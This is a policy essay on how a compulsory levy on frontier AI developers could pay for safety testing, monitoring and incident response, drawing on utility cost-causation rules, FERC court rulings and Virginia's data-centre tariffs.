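# Charging AI Developers for Safety Oversight: Cost Causation as the Basis for a Levy

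## What AI oversight does, what it costs and who pays now

A levy on AI developers is a compulsory charge on the companies that build the most capable AI models, and it pays for oversight of those companies. Oversight means testing the models, monitoring them in use, and responding when something goes wrong. Taxpayers now pay for most of the public share of this work. Several AI laws and bills would move some of the cost to developers, and their drafters have to decide how much each developer owes.

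Regulators of electricity, gas and telephone companies have long faced a similar problem, because they must divide the cost of one network among many customers. They usually start from cost causation, the rule that a charge should reflect the costs that the paying party causes. If a new factory requires a utility to build a larger substation, the factory should pay for it, and households elsewhere on the network should not. US courts have ruled on how closely the charge must match the cost. The main rival rule is beneficiary pays, under which those who gain from the spending pay roughly in proportion to their gain. The two rules can assign the same cost to different payers. For example, a developer may make a safety test necessary by deciding to train a powerful model, but the people the test protects are mostly members of the public.

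### Frontier models and the work of overseeing them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of what current systems can do, and a frontier developer is a company that trains one. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, defines a frontier model more precisely as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and puts its heavier duties on developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), an analysis of a regulatory proposal by OpenAI, counts roughly five frontier laboratories.

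Evaluation is the first of the three activities that a levy might pay for. An evaluator gets access to a model, usually before its release, and sets it tasks that stand in for some danger, such as finding flaws in software or answering questions that someone trying to make a biological weapon would ask. Specialists then judge whether the model gives an attacker real help or goes beyond its instructions. According to Khan, the US government already has secure computers, classified intelligence and expertise in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but lacks access to the models, current methods for testing them, and people with the skills of the developers' own staff. Much of an evaluation budget therefore goes on salaries, because evaluators must compete for staff with the companies they test.

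Monitoring takes place between tests and after release. The overseer reads developers' safety plans and reports, checks whether the companies do what they promised, and tracks how fast capabilities are rising. Khan points out that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control (a system escaping its operators' direction) or recursive self-improvement (AI speeding up the development of further AI). Part of a monitoring budget therefore has to pay for developing these measures.

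When something goes wrong, incident responders establish what the model did and why, help contain the damage, and warn others who may be exposed. This work is already needed. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked the latest British funding to security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing. But it is unclear which events call for incident response. Khan compares the phrase "critical safety incident" in OpenAI's proposal with a 2022 US law on reporting cyberattacks, which still has no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. This is a practical difficulty for a levy, since an overseer cannot recover the cost of incidents until someone decides which events count.

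### The overseers and their budgets

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does this work. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In 2026 it changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but most documents about its funding use the older name. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the center is allocated $10 million a year, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Developers cooperate with it voluntarily.

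Officials and legislators have said that CAISI's present budget is too small. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in January that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). In June the House Science Committee advanced a bill to put the centre into law, and its sponsors also want to authorise funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The administration has requested an increase from $11.0 million to $28.0 million in fiscal year 2027, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). The starting figure is a little above the $10 million that ABC News gives. The same request would cut the budget of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, from $1,183.9 million to $854.0 million, excluding projects that Congress earmarks.

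Congress is still negotiating FY27 appropriations, and the current stopgap spending law expires on 11 December 2026, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Under a stopgap, agencies normally keep spending at about the previous year's rate.

The amount of funding matters more than it would for an ordinary research office, because the strength of a testing rule can depend on it. OpenAI's proposal would require developers to submit models to CAISI before release, but they could release them once a deadline had passed, even if CAISI had not finished testing. Khan concludes that the requirement would constrain developers only in proportion to CAISI's capacity. If an overseer had money for only two thorough tests a year, a third model could be released without one.

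Britain spends far more on its AI Security Institute, which tests the most powerful models before release and researches their risks. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* describes the institute as a directorate within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT (2025) allotted it £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the following four years, with the aim of maintaining current operations. DSIT calls these figures a guide and reserves the right to move research money between years and programmes.

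In October 2026 the government announced an additional £120 million for the institute on top of that plan (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026), which Hürriyet Daily News converts to $161 million. At that rate the planned £60 million a year is about $80 million, eight times CAISI's allocation. If the institute spent the extra money evenly over the three years from 2027/28 to 2029/30, which is an illustrative assumption, its budget would reach £100 million a year.

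The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the makers of general-purpose models under the AI Act. The EU budget pays for it.

Private evaluators make up the rest of the field. METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks, is funded mainly by donations. It has accepted free model access and computing credits from developers but has declined payment for its evaluations. OpenAI funded one of its investigations with such credits, which raises problems of its own. Some firms sell security testing directly to developers, so the company being tested is also the customer.

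| Body | Latest budget | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI (United States) | $10 million a year; request of $28 million for fiscal year 2027 | US taxpayers, through NIST |
| AI Security Institute (United Kingdom) | £60 million a year to 2029/30 (about $80 million), plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | UK taxpayers, through DSIT |
| AI Office (European Union) | Part of the European Commission's spending | The EU budget |
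| METR | Set by its fundraising | Donors, with model access and credits from developers |

These sums are small compared with what the developers earn. OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, according to its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar. CAISI's $10 million is 0.05 per cent of that, and the British institute's £60 million is about 0.4 per cent. Including the other frontier developers' revenue and the growth in the year since would make these percentages smaller.

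The comparison shows that developers could afford to pay, but not whether they should. Under cost causation, a payer's income does not in itself affect the charge, so a wealthy household and a poor one that impose the same costs on an electricity network should pay the same. A regulator may still use revenue later as an allocator, the measure that divides a pool of spending among the payers. Revenue is then a proxy for something harder to observe, such as how widely people use a developer's models, and the regulator has to defend it on that ground.

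Developers already make some contributions without a levy. The Treasury's October package includes £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, which OpenAI and Anthropic will support with up to £200 million in credits for the use of their models. At face value, the full £200 million is more than three years of the AI Security Institute's planned budget. The credits cost the companies less than that, though, because a company can normally supply its own model for less than it charges customers. The donors also decide who receives the credits, and the recipient can spend them only on the donor's products. Under a levy, the payer would decide neither who receives the money nor what it is spent on.

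### Direct, joint and standby costs

Before assigning costs, utility accountants separate the spending that one customer visibly causes from the spending that serves many. The same division works for AI oversight, though less neatly. DSIT and NIST publish a single total for each institute, so the categories below are inferred from their lists of activities.

A direct cost is spending that an overseer can trace to one developer. The clearest example is the cost of testing a single model before release, which includes staff time, computing time and the fees of any outside specialists. An overseer that keeps timesheets by project can get this figure from its records. If developer A submits four models in a year and developer B submits one, A's direct cost will probably be higher, and few people would think it unfair for A to pay more.

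A joint cost is incurred for several developers at once and cannot be traced to any one of them. Developing the methods that Khan finds missing would be a joint cost. Suppose an overseer spends two years devising a reliable test for loss of control and then uses it on every frontier model. The test would have cost much the same for one developer as for five. The cost cannot be attributed to any one of the five, because each alone would have made the test necessary. Assessing the state of AI progress, one of the tasks that Gates and Szakal list for CAISI, also creates a joint cost.

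Standby cost is what the overseer spends on being ready to act, whether or not an incident occurs. The overseer pays investigators on call for AI incidents even in a year with no incidents, just as a city pays its fire brigade in a year with no fires. Standby cost depends on the worst event the overseer wants to be able to handle, unlike other joint costs such as developing a test method, which depend on how much the overseer wants to develop. One developer with a very dangerous model could therefore raise the standby cost for everybody, even if its model never causes harm.

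Real programmes mix the categories. The Treasury's package includes £70 million for a National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre, which will use AI tools to look for security flaws across critical infrastructure and the wider economy. Some of that money pays for daily scanning, and some presumably covers the standby cost of keeping people and systems ready for a serious attack. It is doubtful that AI developers should be charged for any of it, since criminals and careless software firms also make such a centre necessary.

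A cost can also move from one category to another. If an overseer builds a simulated company network to test one developer's model, the cost is direct at first. Once the overseer reuses the network for three other developers, the cost looks joint, and the first developer can reasonably complain if it paid for everything. Utilities face the same problem when they extend a power line for one customer and others later connect to it.

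The government can trace some oversight spending to particular developers but may be unable to charge them for it. For example, the tasks that Gates and Szakal list include analyzing frontier models from China, whose developers a US levy might never reach. The government can leave this cost with taxpayers or add it to the bills of domestic developers, who did not cause it. Cost causation supports leaving it with taxpayers. One could argue for charging domestic developers because they benefit from knowing what foreign models can do, but that is a beneficiary-pays argument.

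### Fees, levies, taxes and fines

Governments collect money from companies under several names, and the names have legal consequences. The distinctions below are the usual ones, but legal systems draw them in different places, and courts often go by how a charge works rather than what it is called.

A fee is a payment for a particular service or permission, made by the party that receives it. For example, a developer pays a fee when it applies for a licence and covers the cost of processing the application. The amount should be related to the cost of the service, and a company that never applies owes nothing.

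A levy is a compulsory charge on a defined group of firms, here to pay for overseeing them. It differs from a fee because a firm owes it for belonging to the group, even if the firm asked for nothing and received no service of its own. A frontier developer that released no model in a given year might owe no testing fee but still owe its share of a levy, because the overseer maintained its methods and employed its investigators all year.

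The government may spend the proceeds of a tax on anything and set the rate according to how much it wants to raise. A one per cent charge on AI companies' revenue that went to hospitals and roads would be a tax, whatever the statute called it. A charge on the same companies that went only to AI oversight, but raised ten times what oversight costs, would also look like a tax. This is one reason why accounting for the cost of oversight matters legally as well as for fairness.

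A fine is a penalty for breaking a rule, so a company that obeys the rules pays nothing. The amount reflects the gravity of the breach and the need to deter others. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, the Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That ceiling is unrelated to the cost of investigating the breach. A levy does not imply wrongdoing, and a careful developer owes as much as a careless one unless the formula includes a risk-based charge, which rises with a measure of the payer's own risk.

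One regime can use all of these. An overseer could charge a fee for each pre-release test, recover its joint and standby costs through a levy, and fine a developer that hides an incident, while general taxation pays for the study of foreign models. If developers hire private bodies directly to do the testing, the direct costs never enter the public accounts, and a levy only has to cover the remaining costs. Khan notes that with so few frontier laboratories, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new private market of assessors. The choice between government and private assessment would also determine how much money passes through a levy.

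### From spending to invoice

Suppose an overseer spends $32 million a year, somewhat more than the request for CAISI, and the law covers five developers, A to E. The figures in this example are illustrative.

The overseer first defines the cost pool, the total that the levy is meant to recover in the period. Of the $32 million, $4 million is spent analysing models from foreign developers whom the law does not cover. The legislature has taxpayers pay for that work, so the pool is $28 million. Deciding what to include in the pool is partly political, and it can change the bills more than any later refinement of the formula.

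Next the overseer uses timesheets and computing records to trace $8 million to tests of particular models: $3 million for A, $2 million for B, $1.5 million for C, $1 million for D and $0.5 million for E. The remaining $20 million is joint and standby cost, which the overseer needs an allocator to divide. Here it uses each developer's share of the group's revenue, which is 40, 25, 20, 10 and 5 per cent. It then invoices each developer for the sum of the two parts.

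| Developer | Direct cost ($m) | Share of the remaining $20m ($m) | Invoice ($m) | Corrected charge ($m) | Credit ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 8.0 | 11.0 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| B | 2.0 | 5.0 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| C | 1.5 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 5.1 | 0.4 |
| D | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| E | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| Total | 8.0 | 20.0 | 28.0 | 25.0 | 3.0 |

The last two columns show a correction made at the end of the year, because the invoices were based on a forecast that was too high. B withdrew a model halfway through its test, so B's direct cost was $1 million instead of $2 million. The overseer also filled some posts late and spent only $18 million on joint and standby work. Actual spending was $25 million. The overseer reruns the formula on the actual figures and credits the difference to each developer's next bill. B receives half of the total credit because the saving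 from the abandoned test goes to B alone.

In this example about 71 per cent of the pool is untraceable, so the choice of allocator determines how most of the money is divided. With an equal split of the $20 million, each developer would owe $4 million on top of its direct cost. E's invoice would rise from $1.5 million to $4.5 million and A's would fall from $11 million to $7 million, although the overseer would have done the same work. A real overseer that spends heavily on research and readiness might have an even larger untraceable share. Better record-keeping would shrink that share somewhat, but it could not trace the salary of an investigator who spent the year on standby to any particular developer.

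The correction can also increase what developers owe. If a serious incident pushed spending to $35 million, the overseer would have to collect another $7 million from them or find it elsewhere. An overseer that can always pass on overruns has little reason to avoid them, so a levy law would need a limit, such as a budget that the legislature approves in advance or a cap on yearly increases. The risk of a cap is that the response to a large incident is the spending most likely to exceed it.

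## How utility regulators decide who caused a cost

The overseer in the five-developer example divided its $20 million of untraceable spending by revenue without having to show that revenue caused the spending. Utility regulators do have to show something like this causal link. Customers can challenge a charge in court, and US judges have built up a body of rulings on what counts as causing a cost.

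In the United States, state commissions set most household electricity prices, while the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate gas pipelines and electricity transmission. A regulator normally first decides how much a utility may collect in a year, which corresponds to a levy's cost pool. It then divides that total among classes of customers, such as households, shops and factories, and sets the prices each class pays. Cost causation matters most when the regulator divides the total, which it usually does using a cost-of-service study.

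### Inside a cost-of-service study

The Regulatory Assistance Project's *Electric Cost Allocation for a New Era*, a manual for US regulators, describes a traditional study in three steps. The first is functionalisation, or sorting the utility's accounts by purpose. The main functions are generation (power plants), transmission (high-voltage lines), distribution (local lines), and billing and customer service. The sorting mostly follows the utility's own books, but a line that only connects one power plant to the grid may be recorded as transmission although its purpose is generation.

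Analysts first consider causation at the next step, classification, when they ask what drives each cost. Demand-related costs depend on how much power customers draw at busy times, because the utility has to build enough equipment for those hours. Energy-related costs, such as fuel, depend on how much electricity customers use over the whole year. Customer-related costs, such as sending out bills, depend on the number of customers.

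In the last step, allocation, analysts choose an allocator for each category of cost and calculate each class's share of that allocator. There are many allocators for demand alone. One measures each class's share of use in the single busiest hour of the year. Another, the 12-coincident-peak method or 12-CP, averages each class's share of use in the busiest hour of each month. The choice can matter a great deal to a class with unusual patterns of use. In the manual's sample data, street lights account for none of the demand in the system's busiest hour, which falls in daylight, but 11 per cent if analysts instead add up each class's demand in its own busiest hour at the substations.

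The manual also gives an example of a utility with $370 million of costs and two customer classes, households and businesses. Households make up 90 per cent of customers and 60 per cent of demand in the busiest hour. They use half of all the electricity and 55 per cent of what the utility supplies in peak periods. The manual's table divides the same costs between the two classes twice, using a different set of allocators each time.

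| Cost | Total ($m) | Households' share, older method ($m) | Households' share, newer method ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseload power plants | 100 | 60.0 | 50.0 |
| Peaking power plants | 50 | 30.0 | 27.5 |
| Fuel | 100 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Transmission | 20 | 12.0 | 10.3 |
| Local lines | 50 | 37.5 | 25.6 |
| Transformers | 20 | 18.0 | 10.3 |
| Meters | 10 | 9.0 | 7.1 |
| Billing and collection | 20 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
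| Total | 370 | 234.5 | 198.8 |

The older method treats every power plant as built for the busiest hour, so households pay 60 per cent of the $100 million for baseload plants. Because baseload plants run almost all the time, the newer method charges households according to their share of total use, which is half. The difference is proportionally larger for transformers. Households pay $18 million under the older method, which splits the cost according to the number of customers, and about $10 million under the newer one, which splits it mainly according to energy use.

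Overall, the newer method cuts the households' bill by 15 per cent and raises the businesses' bill by 26 per cent, although the utility has spent the same amount. Both are "cost of service" results. Some large customers still propose the older method, and consumer advocates often favour something like the newer one. The Regulatory Assistance Project calls the contrast a caricature, but expects most well-developed studies to fall between the two.

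Some regulators limit disputes by choosing the methods in advance. Washington State's rule *WAC 480-85-060* prescribes how to functionalise, classify and allocate costs. A party may also file a modified study, but must explain each change and show that it materially improves the study and is in the public interest. Elsewhere, regulators often treat a study as a guide. The Regulatory Assistance Project notes that they frequently depart from the strict results, for instance to avoid a sudden jump in bills for one class of customers.

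### Embedded and marginal cost

The $370 million example is an embedded-cost study, which divides the costs on a utility's books in a single year. A marginal-cost study estimates how costs would change, usually over the next five to twenty years, if customers' needs changed. Analysts estimate the cost of each extra unit of service, then multiply it by the number of units each class needs to find what the class would owe. The manual's sample figures include $100 a year for a kilowatt of generating capacity, $80 a year for a customer connection, and 10 cents for a kilowatt-hour in peak periods against 5 cents off-peak.

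The costs a marginal-cost study assigns almost never add up to what the utility needs to collect. Suppose a study assigns $180 million to households and $120 million to businesses, but the utility needs $370 million. A common fix is to raise both amounts by the same percentage, to $222 million and $148 million.

Economists like marginal cost because it shows customers what their next decision will cost. But it varies with spare capacity, so extra power looks cheap when a utility has built too many power plants and expensive when it has built too few. The Regulatory Assistance Project points out that no class of customers caused the bad forecast behind such a mismatch, yet the forecast can shift costs sharply between classes. In the 1990s, telephone regulators addressed this problem by estimating the cost of building the whole network afresh with current technology. Other regulators use embedded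 cost to divide the total among classes and marginal cost to design prices within each class.

For an AI overseer, the two measures would probably differ greatly, because one more model adds little to joint costs such as developing tests. Charges set at marginal cost would leave much of the cost pool unrecovered.

### How benefit became part of the test

Federal energy statutes require only that rates be "just and reasonable". The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and the courts have read cost causation into that phrase. The usual citation is *K N Energy, Inc. v. FERC* (1992), decided by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many challenges to federal agencies.

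The case arose from contracts that gas pipelines signed between 1977 and 1982, in which they promised to pay for gas whether or not they took it. They expected prices to rise, but they were wrong, and the industry faced a loss of several billion dollars. FERC wanted the whole industry to share it. Williston Basin, a pipeline company, planned to absorb a quarter of its loss and recover the rest from customers who bought gas from it. FERC rejected the plan, and Williston Basin then put a surcharge on everyone who used its pipes, including K N Energy, which only paid the pipeline to move gas that K N already owned.

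FERC did not dispute that customers like K N had played no part in causing the loss. It argued that they would benefit from settling the problem and from the more open gas market that would follow. The court repeated that rates must "reflect to some degree the costs actually caused by the customer" who pays, but it allowed FERC to depart from the rule for this unusual and temporary problem. It also suggested that benefit might be "another prism" for looking at causation, with the people who gain from spending counted among its contributing causes.

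K N still won because the court found FERC's reasons inadequate. FERC had said that busier pipelines would make K N's service cheaper, but K N's price had gone up. FERC also could not explain why it let pipelines recover their entire loss from gas buyers under one method but barred Williston Basin from recovering three-quarters of its loss from them under another. FERC's lawyers described further benefits in their brief, but the court refused to consider reasons that FERC had not given in its decision.

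The Seventh Circuit's *Illinois Commerce Commission v. FERC* (2009) made benefit a practical test of who caused a cost. PJM, which runs the grid from the Chicago area to the mid-Atlantic coast, had previously charged utilities for new lines according to how much each utility benefited. For new lines of 500 kilovolts or more, FERC approved a different rule, under which every utility in the region would raise its rates by the same amount. Almost all of these lines would be in the east. Commonwealth Edison, the Chicago utility, would have paid nothing for one eastern project under the old rule, but it estimated its share under the new rule at $480 million.

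Judge Posner, writing for the majority, found no data in FERC's decisions and "not even the roughest estimate" of what midwestern utilities would gain. FERC's lawyer conceded that it would be unreasonable to charge $480 million for a benefit of $1 million. The court sent the rule back to FERC. It also explained that benefit can count as causation because the builders might have delayed the lines or never built them if they had not expected the utility to contribute. This argument fails if the eastern utilities would have built the lines anyway, since Chicago would still have benefited but would not have caused any of the cost.

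Judge Cudahy dissented on the new lines. He thought a uniform charge was simple to apply and would encourage construction without endless disputes over who should pay. He also noted that fifteen of PJM's seventeen members supported sharing the costs. The judges agreed about existing lines. American Electric Power wanted eastern utilities to help pay for lines it had built years earlier for its own customers, and the court upheld FERC's refusal. Charging for a cost already incurred moves money between companies without changing what anyone builds.

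Allocating a cost by who benefits from it usually gives a similar result to allocating it by who caused it. When the two conflict, the Regulatory Assistance Project thinks benefit is usually the better guide.

### Charging for readiness

Utilities have standby costs too, for example when they promise customers backup power. The D.C. Circuit's *Cogeneration Association of California v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2008) concerned how to charge for that promise. Some Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) customers generated their own electricity and needed the grid mainly when their generators failed. Together, their contracts entitled them to draw up to 600 megawatts at any time.

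PG&E charged its other customers by the 12-CP method. Under that method the standby customers would have paid very little, because in most months few of their generators failed during the busiest hour. PG&E instead estimated what fraction of the 600 megawatts it needed to hold in reserve. It used 12 per cent for regional transmission and 38 per cent for local transmission, a weighted average of about 27 per cent. The standby customers therefore paid as if they used about 162 megawatts, and their rate rose from $0.26 to $0.35 per kilowatt.

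The court upheld FERC's approval of the charge. The customers admitted that PG&E incurred costs by standing ready, and the majority accepted that a measure of use in the busiest hour would miss some of those costs. Street lights also use little power at the busiest time, but PG&E knows when they will come on and can't know when a factory's generator will break down. PG&E had also checked the 38 per cent figure, which dated from 1993, against 2001 data from six areas. The largest standby customer in each area accounted for 37 per cent of the area's standby demand on average, so the charge roughly matched the cost of being ready for that customer's generator to fail.

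Judge Randolph accepted the majority's legal rule but thought FERC had not met it. FERC's lawyer had admitted that nobody had ever calculated what it cost PG&E to stand ready. Randolph wrote that without even an approximate figure, FERC could not know whether that cost justified a rate four times higher than 12-CP would have produced. The objection is serious because the 27 per cent figure estimated how much power the customers might need, and PG&E never showed how many dollars that need added to its costs. An AI overseer could avoid this problem fairly easily by keeping separate accounts for its standby staff and equipment.

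### New customers and old ones

When a new customer's arrival coincides with a new cost, regulators can charge that customer for all of it, which is called incremental pricing, or spread it across all customers, which is called rolled-in pricing. In the D.C. Circuit's *BNP Paribas Energy Trading GP v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2014), the new cost was for base gas, which stays permanently in a storage field to maintain the pressure that pushes customers' own gas out.

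The original customers had supplied the cushion in the 1970s and early 1980s, and had the right to buy their share back at the old price if they left. Two of them left, passed their storage space to newcomers including BNP Paribas, and bought back their gas at about $0.89 per dekatherm when the market price was about $6. The operator then had to buy 3.4 million dekatherms to refill the field. FERC let it charge only the newcomers for this gas. FERC reasoned that the newcomers' arrival was the immediate cause of the purchase and that the older customers deserved credit for having supported the field during a gas shortage.

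The court set the decision aside. The cushion held up everyone's gas, so the older customers who stayed needed the replacement as much as the newcomers did. Customers cause a cost by continuing to use a service as well as by starting to use it. Charging both groups for the capacity also makes every customer consider whether its own use is worth the cost. The court said that fairness can sometimes override cost causation, but FERC had not explained why help given decades earlier should earn a permanent discount.

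The judges suggested a better argument for FERC to consider. The older customers who stayed were giving up the profit they could have made by leaving and selling their cheap gas, so in a sense they were already paying.

A similar dispute could arise in AI oversight. A company that trained its first frontier model after the overseer had expanded its staff might look like the cause of the expansion. The company could answer that the staff is still needed because established developers continue to train models.

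The D.C. Circuit's *Antero Resources Corporation v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2025) involved a clearer cause. Antero, a gas producer, wanted more room on a pipeline to the Gulf Coast, so the pipeline company added compressors and Antero agreed to pay for their construction. The dispute was over the charge for the fuel that powers the compressors. Fuel use rises steeply as a pipe fills. FERC let the company charge Antero as if its gas always entered the pipe last, at the most expensive point, while the other shippers paid an average based on their own gas. In 2021 Antero's fuel rate was 7.62 per cent of its gas, compared with 2.43 per cent for the other shippers.

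Suppose that moving 90 units of gas takes 2 units of fuel and moving 100 units takes 2.8. If one shipper's 10 units always count as the last, that shipper pays 0.8 units of fuel, or 8 per cent of its gas, while the others pay about 2.2 per cent. If nobody counts as last, everyone pays 2.8 per cent. The 8 per cent rate makes sense only if there is a good reason to count that shipper's gas as last.

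FERC reasoned that the expansion would not have happened "but for" Antero. The court accepted that Antero had prompted the new compressors but held that this could not justify the fuel rate, because every shipper's gas helped to fill the pipe. Joint studies by Antero and the pipeline company had also shown that the compressors did not affect fuel costs when the pipe ran below 80 per cent of its old capacity, saved fuel between 80 and 100 per cent, and raised fuel costs only above 100 per cent. Average use in 2021 was below 75 per cent. The rule would also have placed a shipper that joined years later ahead of Antero in the queue. The court left open whether Antero could owe the top rate when the pipe was full enough for the expansion to raise fuel costs.

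### How much precision courts demand

*City Utilities of Springfield, Missouri v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (D.C. Circuit, August 2026) dealt with how finely a regulator has to trace benefits. The Southwest Power Pool runs the grid in much of the central United States and divides its region into eighteen pricing zones. Who pays for a transmission facility depends on its voltage. The whole region pays for facilities of 300 kilovolts or more. The local zone pays 67 per cent and the region 33 per cent for those between 100 and 300 kilovolts, and the local zone pays for anything below 100 kilovolts.

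Four mid-voltage facilities in central and western Kansas no longer fitted this pattern. Wind farms had spread across the area and were sending power elsewhere. At these four facilities, 73 to 96 per cent of the flow from generators in the zone came from generators that did not serve local customers, compared with about 27 per cent at comparable facilities in the region. The pool proposed to charge the whole region for all the remaining costs, and FERC approved.

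Utilities elsewhere in the region objected that the Kansas zone already received benefits worth about 3.7 times its transmission costs. They also argued that FERC should have checked whether each of the other seventeen zones benefited enough to justify its higher charges. The court rejected both arguments. The 3.7 figure described the whole zone rather than these four facilities, and the voltage rule, which the objectors had not challenged, had never matched costs to benefits zone by zone. Because the pool had proposed the change, FERC had to decide only whether it was reasonable, not whether it was the best possible rule. The judges shared the objectors' concern that repeated changes for individual facilities could make charges unpredictable.

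Courts allow a wide margin of error in these cases, and they seem to care less about the exact figure than about whether the evidence connects the payer to the cost. The Seventh Circuit said in 2009 that FERC did not have to calculate benefits to the last million dollars, or even "perhaps hundred million dollars", and needed only a plausible reason to believe that they were "at least roughly commensurate" with charges. FERC lost that case because it had no estimate at all. It won in 2026 with studies of where the power went, and in 2008 with data on how much power standby customers might draw, although Judge Randolph thought it also needed a cost in dollars.

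These rulings interpret energy statutes and would not bind an AI overseer. If a court applied a similar standard to a levy, the overseer would need some evidence that developers with more revenue create more oversight work before it could divide the levy by revenue, but the relationship would not have to be exact.

### Data centres in Virginia

Utilities are now applying the same rules to the electricity the AI industry uses. Martucci (2026), in *Large-load tariffs increasingly rely on upfront payments, exit fees, ramp schedules*, cites Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory research showing that the number of special tariffs for very large customers has risen sharply since early 2025. Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres, has gone further than most states in tying costs to the customers who cause them.

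In November 2025, Virginia's State Corporation Commission created a new class for customers of Dominion Energy, the state's largest utility, that need 25 megawatts or more. The class takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Virginian Review's *SCC creates new class for large-scale energy users in Dominion Biennial Review* (2025), some of these customers will have to pay for at least 85 per cent of their contracted transmission and distribution capacity and at least 60 per cent of their contracted generation. Such a data centre that contracts for 100 megawatts and uses only 30 will still pay for 85 megawatts of lines and 60 megawatts of power plants. The minimum protects other customers from paying for equipment that Dominion built to meet demand that never came.

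The commission's other method is direct assignment. On 31 July 2026 it ordered Dominion to draft a policy that makes data centres pay up front towards the substations and lines that connect them to the main grid. All of Dominion's customers had been sharing those costs. According to TechInformed's *Virginia sets path to charge data centers for grid links*, the policy will cover new or expanding large customers that are the "but-for" cause of dedicated equipment. FERC relied on the same phrase in the Antero case, but it is better justified here because a substation that serves one data centre is a direct cost, like the construction costs that Antero never disputed.

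Google and Amazon had asked for voluntary payments, and the commission made them compulsory. It also changed how it allocates Dominion's shared transmission costs, using an amended 12-CP formula. Utility Dive reports that a typical household's monthly bill will therefore rise by $0.94 instead of the $2.90 Dominion had proposed.

The costs of regional lines are harder to assign, because the lines serve many data centres and everyone else. The commission said it might later add some of these costs to the up-front payments or spread them over the whole class of large users, but this needed "a more deliberate approach". Chris Miller of the Piedmont Environmental Council, a conservation group that took part in the case, said the order did not settle who should pay for billions of dollars of regional projects or for the gas plants that Dominion wants to build (Aton, 2026, *Virginia to offload more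 grid costs onto data centers*).

Federal regulators face the same difficulty. In October 2026 FERC approved new transmission rules for large customers of Duke Energy despite concerns that other customers would still bear some of the cost. Commissioner David Rosner called the protections "meaningful, if imperfect" and said consumer protections were "inadequate across the country" (Howland 2026, *FERC approves Duke large load transmission rules despite cost-shift concerns*).

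## Whether developers cause the cost of overseeing them

To justify a levy based on cost causation, a regulator must show that frontier developers cause the cost of overseeing them. Utility regulators can usually skip this step, because a company that requests a grid connection for its data centre wants the electricity and is undisputedly a customer. Frontier developers, however, did not ask for an overseer, whose work mainly protects other people.

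Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that frontier companies should pay for checks by independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses or certifies to assess AI safety. They reason that the companies introduce the potential risks and profit from the products. Drawing on the economist Steven Shavell, they add that the companies know more than outsiders about the dangers but may spend too little on reducing them.

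The point about profit is a beneficiary-pays argument. An argument from causation alone has to be pieced together, and it needs four premises:

1. Oversight spending would not arise without frontier development.
2. Developers are better placed than anyone else to reduce the need for it.
3. A levy limited to the cost of oversight takes no more from developers than they caused.
4. A party that causes a cost and could have reduced it should pay it.

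If all four hold, developers should pay.

### Causes on both sides

Nobody would pay to test frontier models if nobody trained them, but this kind of claim proves less than it seems to. *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) discusses an English case from the 1870s in which the occupiers of a house rebuilt it with a higher wall and stacked timber on the roof, which made their neighbour's chimneys smoke whenever he lit a fire. A jury awarded the neighbour £40, but the Court of Appeal reversed the verdict because it found that he had caused the nuisance himself by lighting fires so close to the wall. Coase thought both sides had caused it, since the smoke would have stopped if either the wall or the fires had gone. The judges could identify a single cause only because they had decided that the occupiers had a right to build.

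Oversight spending has at least three causes of this sort: a developer trains a powerful model, other people are exposed to it, and a legislature decides that the danger needs watching. If any one of them were missing, the money would not be spent. The D.C. Circuit dealt with a similar weakness in the Antero case, where it agreed that Antero had prompted the new compressors but still rejected the fuel charge.

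Coase argued that when bargaining costs little, the parties will reach the same use of resources whatever the law says. A farmer can pay a cattle-raiser to keep two steers instead of three if the third would eat crops worth more than it is. But millions of people cannot negotiate with a handful of AI companies over how carefully to train a model, and Coase accepted that the legal starting point affects the outcome when bargaining is this costly. That is a reason to charge whoever can reduce the cost, so the argument depends mostly on the second premise.

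Developers are strong candidates for the cause of oversight costs because they decide whether to train a model, which safeguards to build, how well to protect it from theft and how much access to give testers. But they control some of these costs more than others. A developer that fixes problems early may save the overseer a second round of tests, but the overseer still has to run the first round to find out whether the developer was careful. One careful company also does little to reduce the number of investigators the overseer keeps on standby. Whether a charge would make developers more careful is a separate question, but a charge that doesn't depend on their behavior gives them no reason to be.

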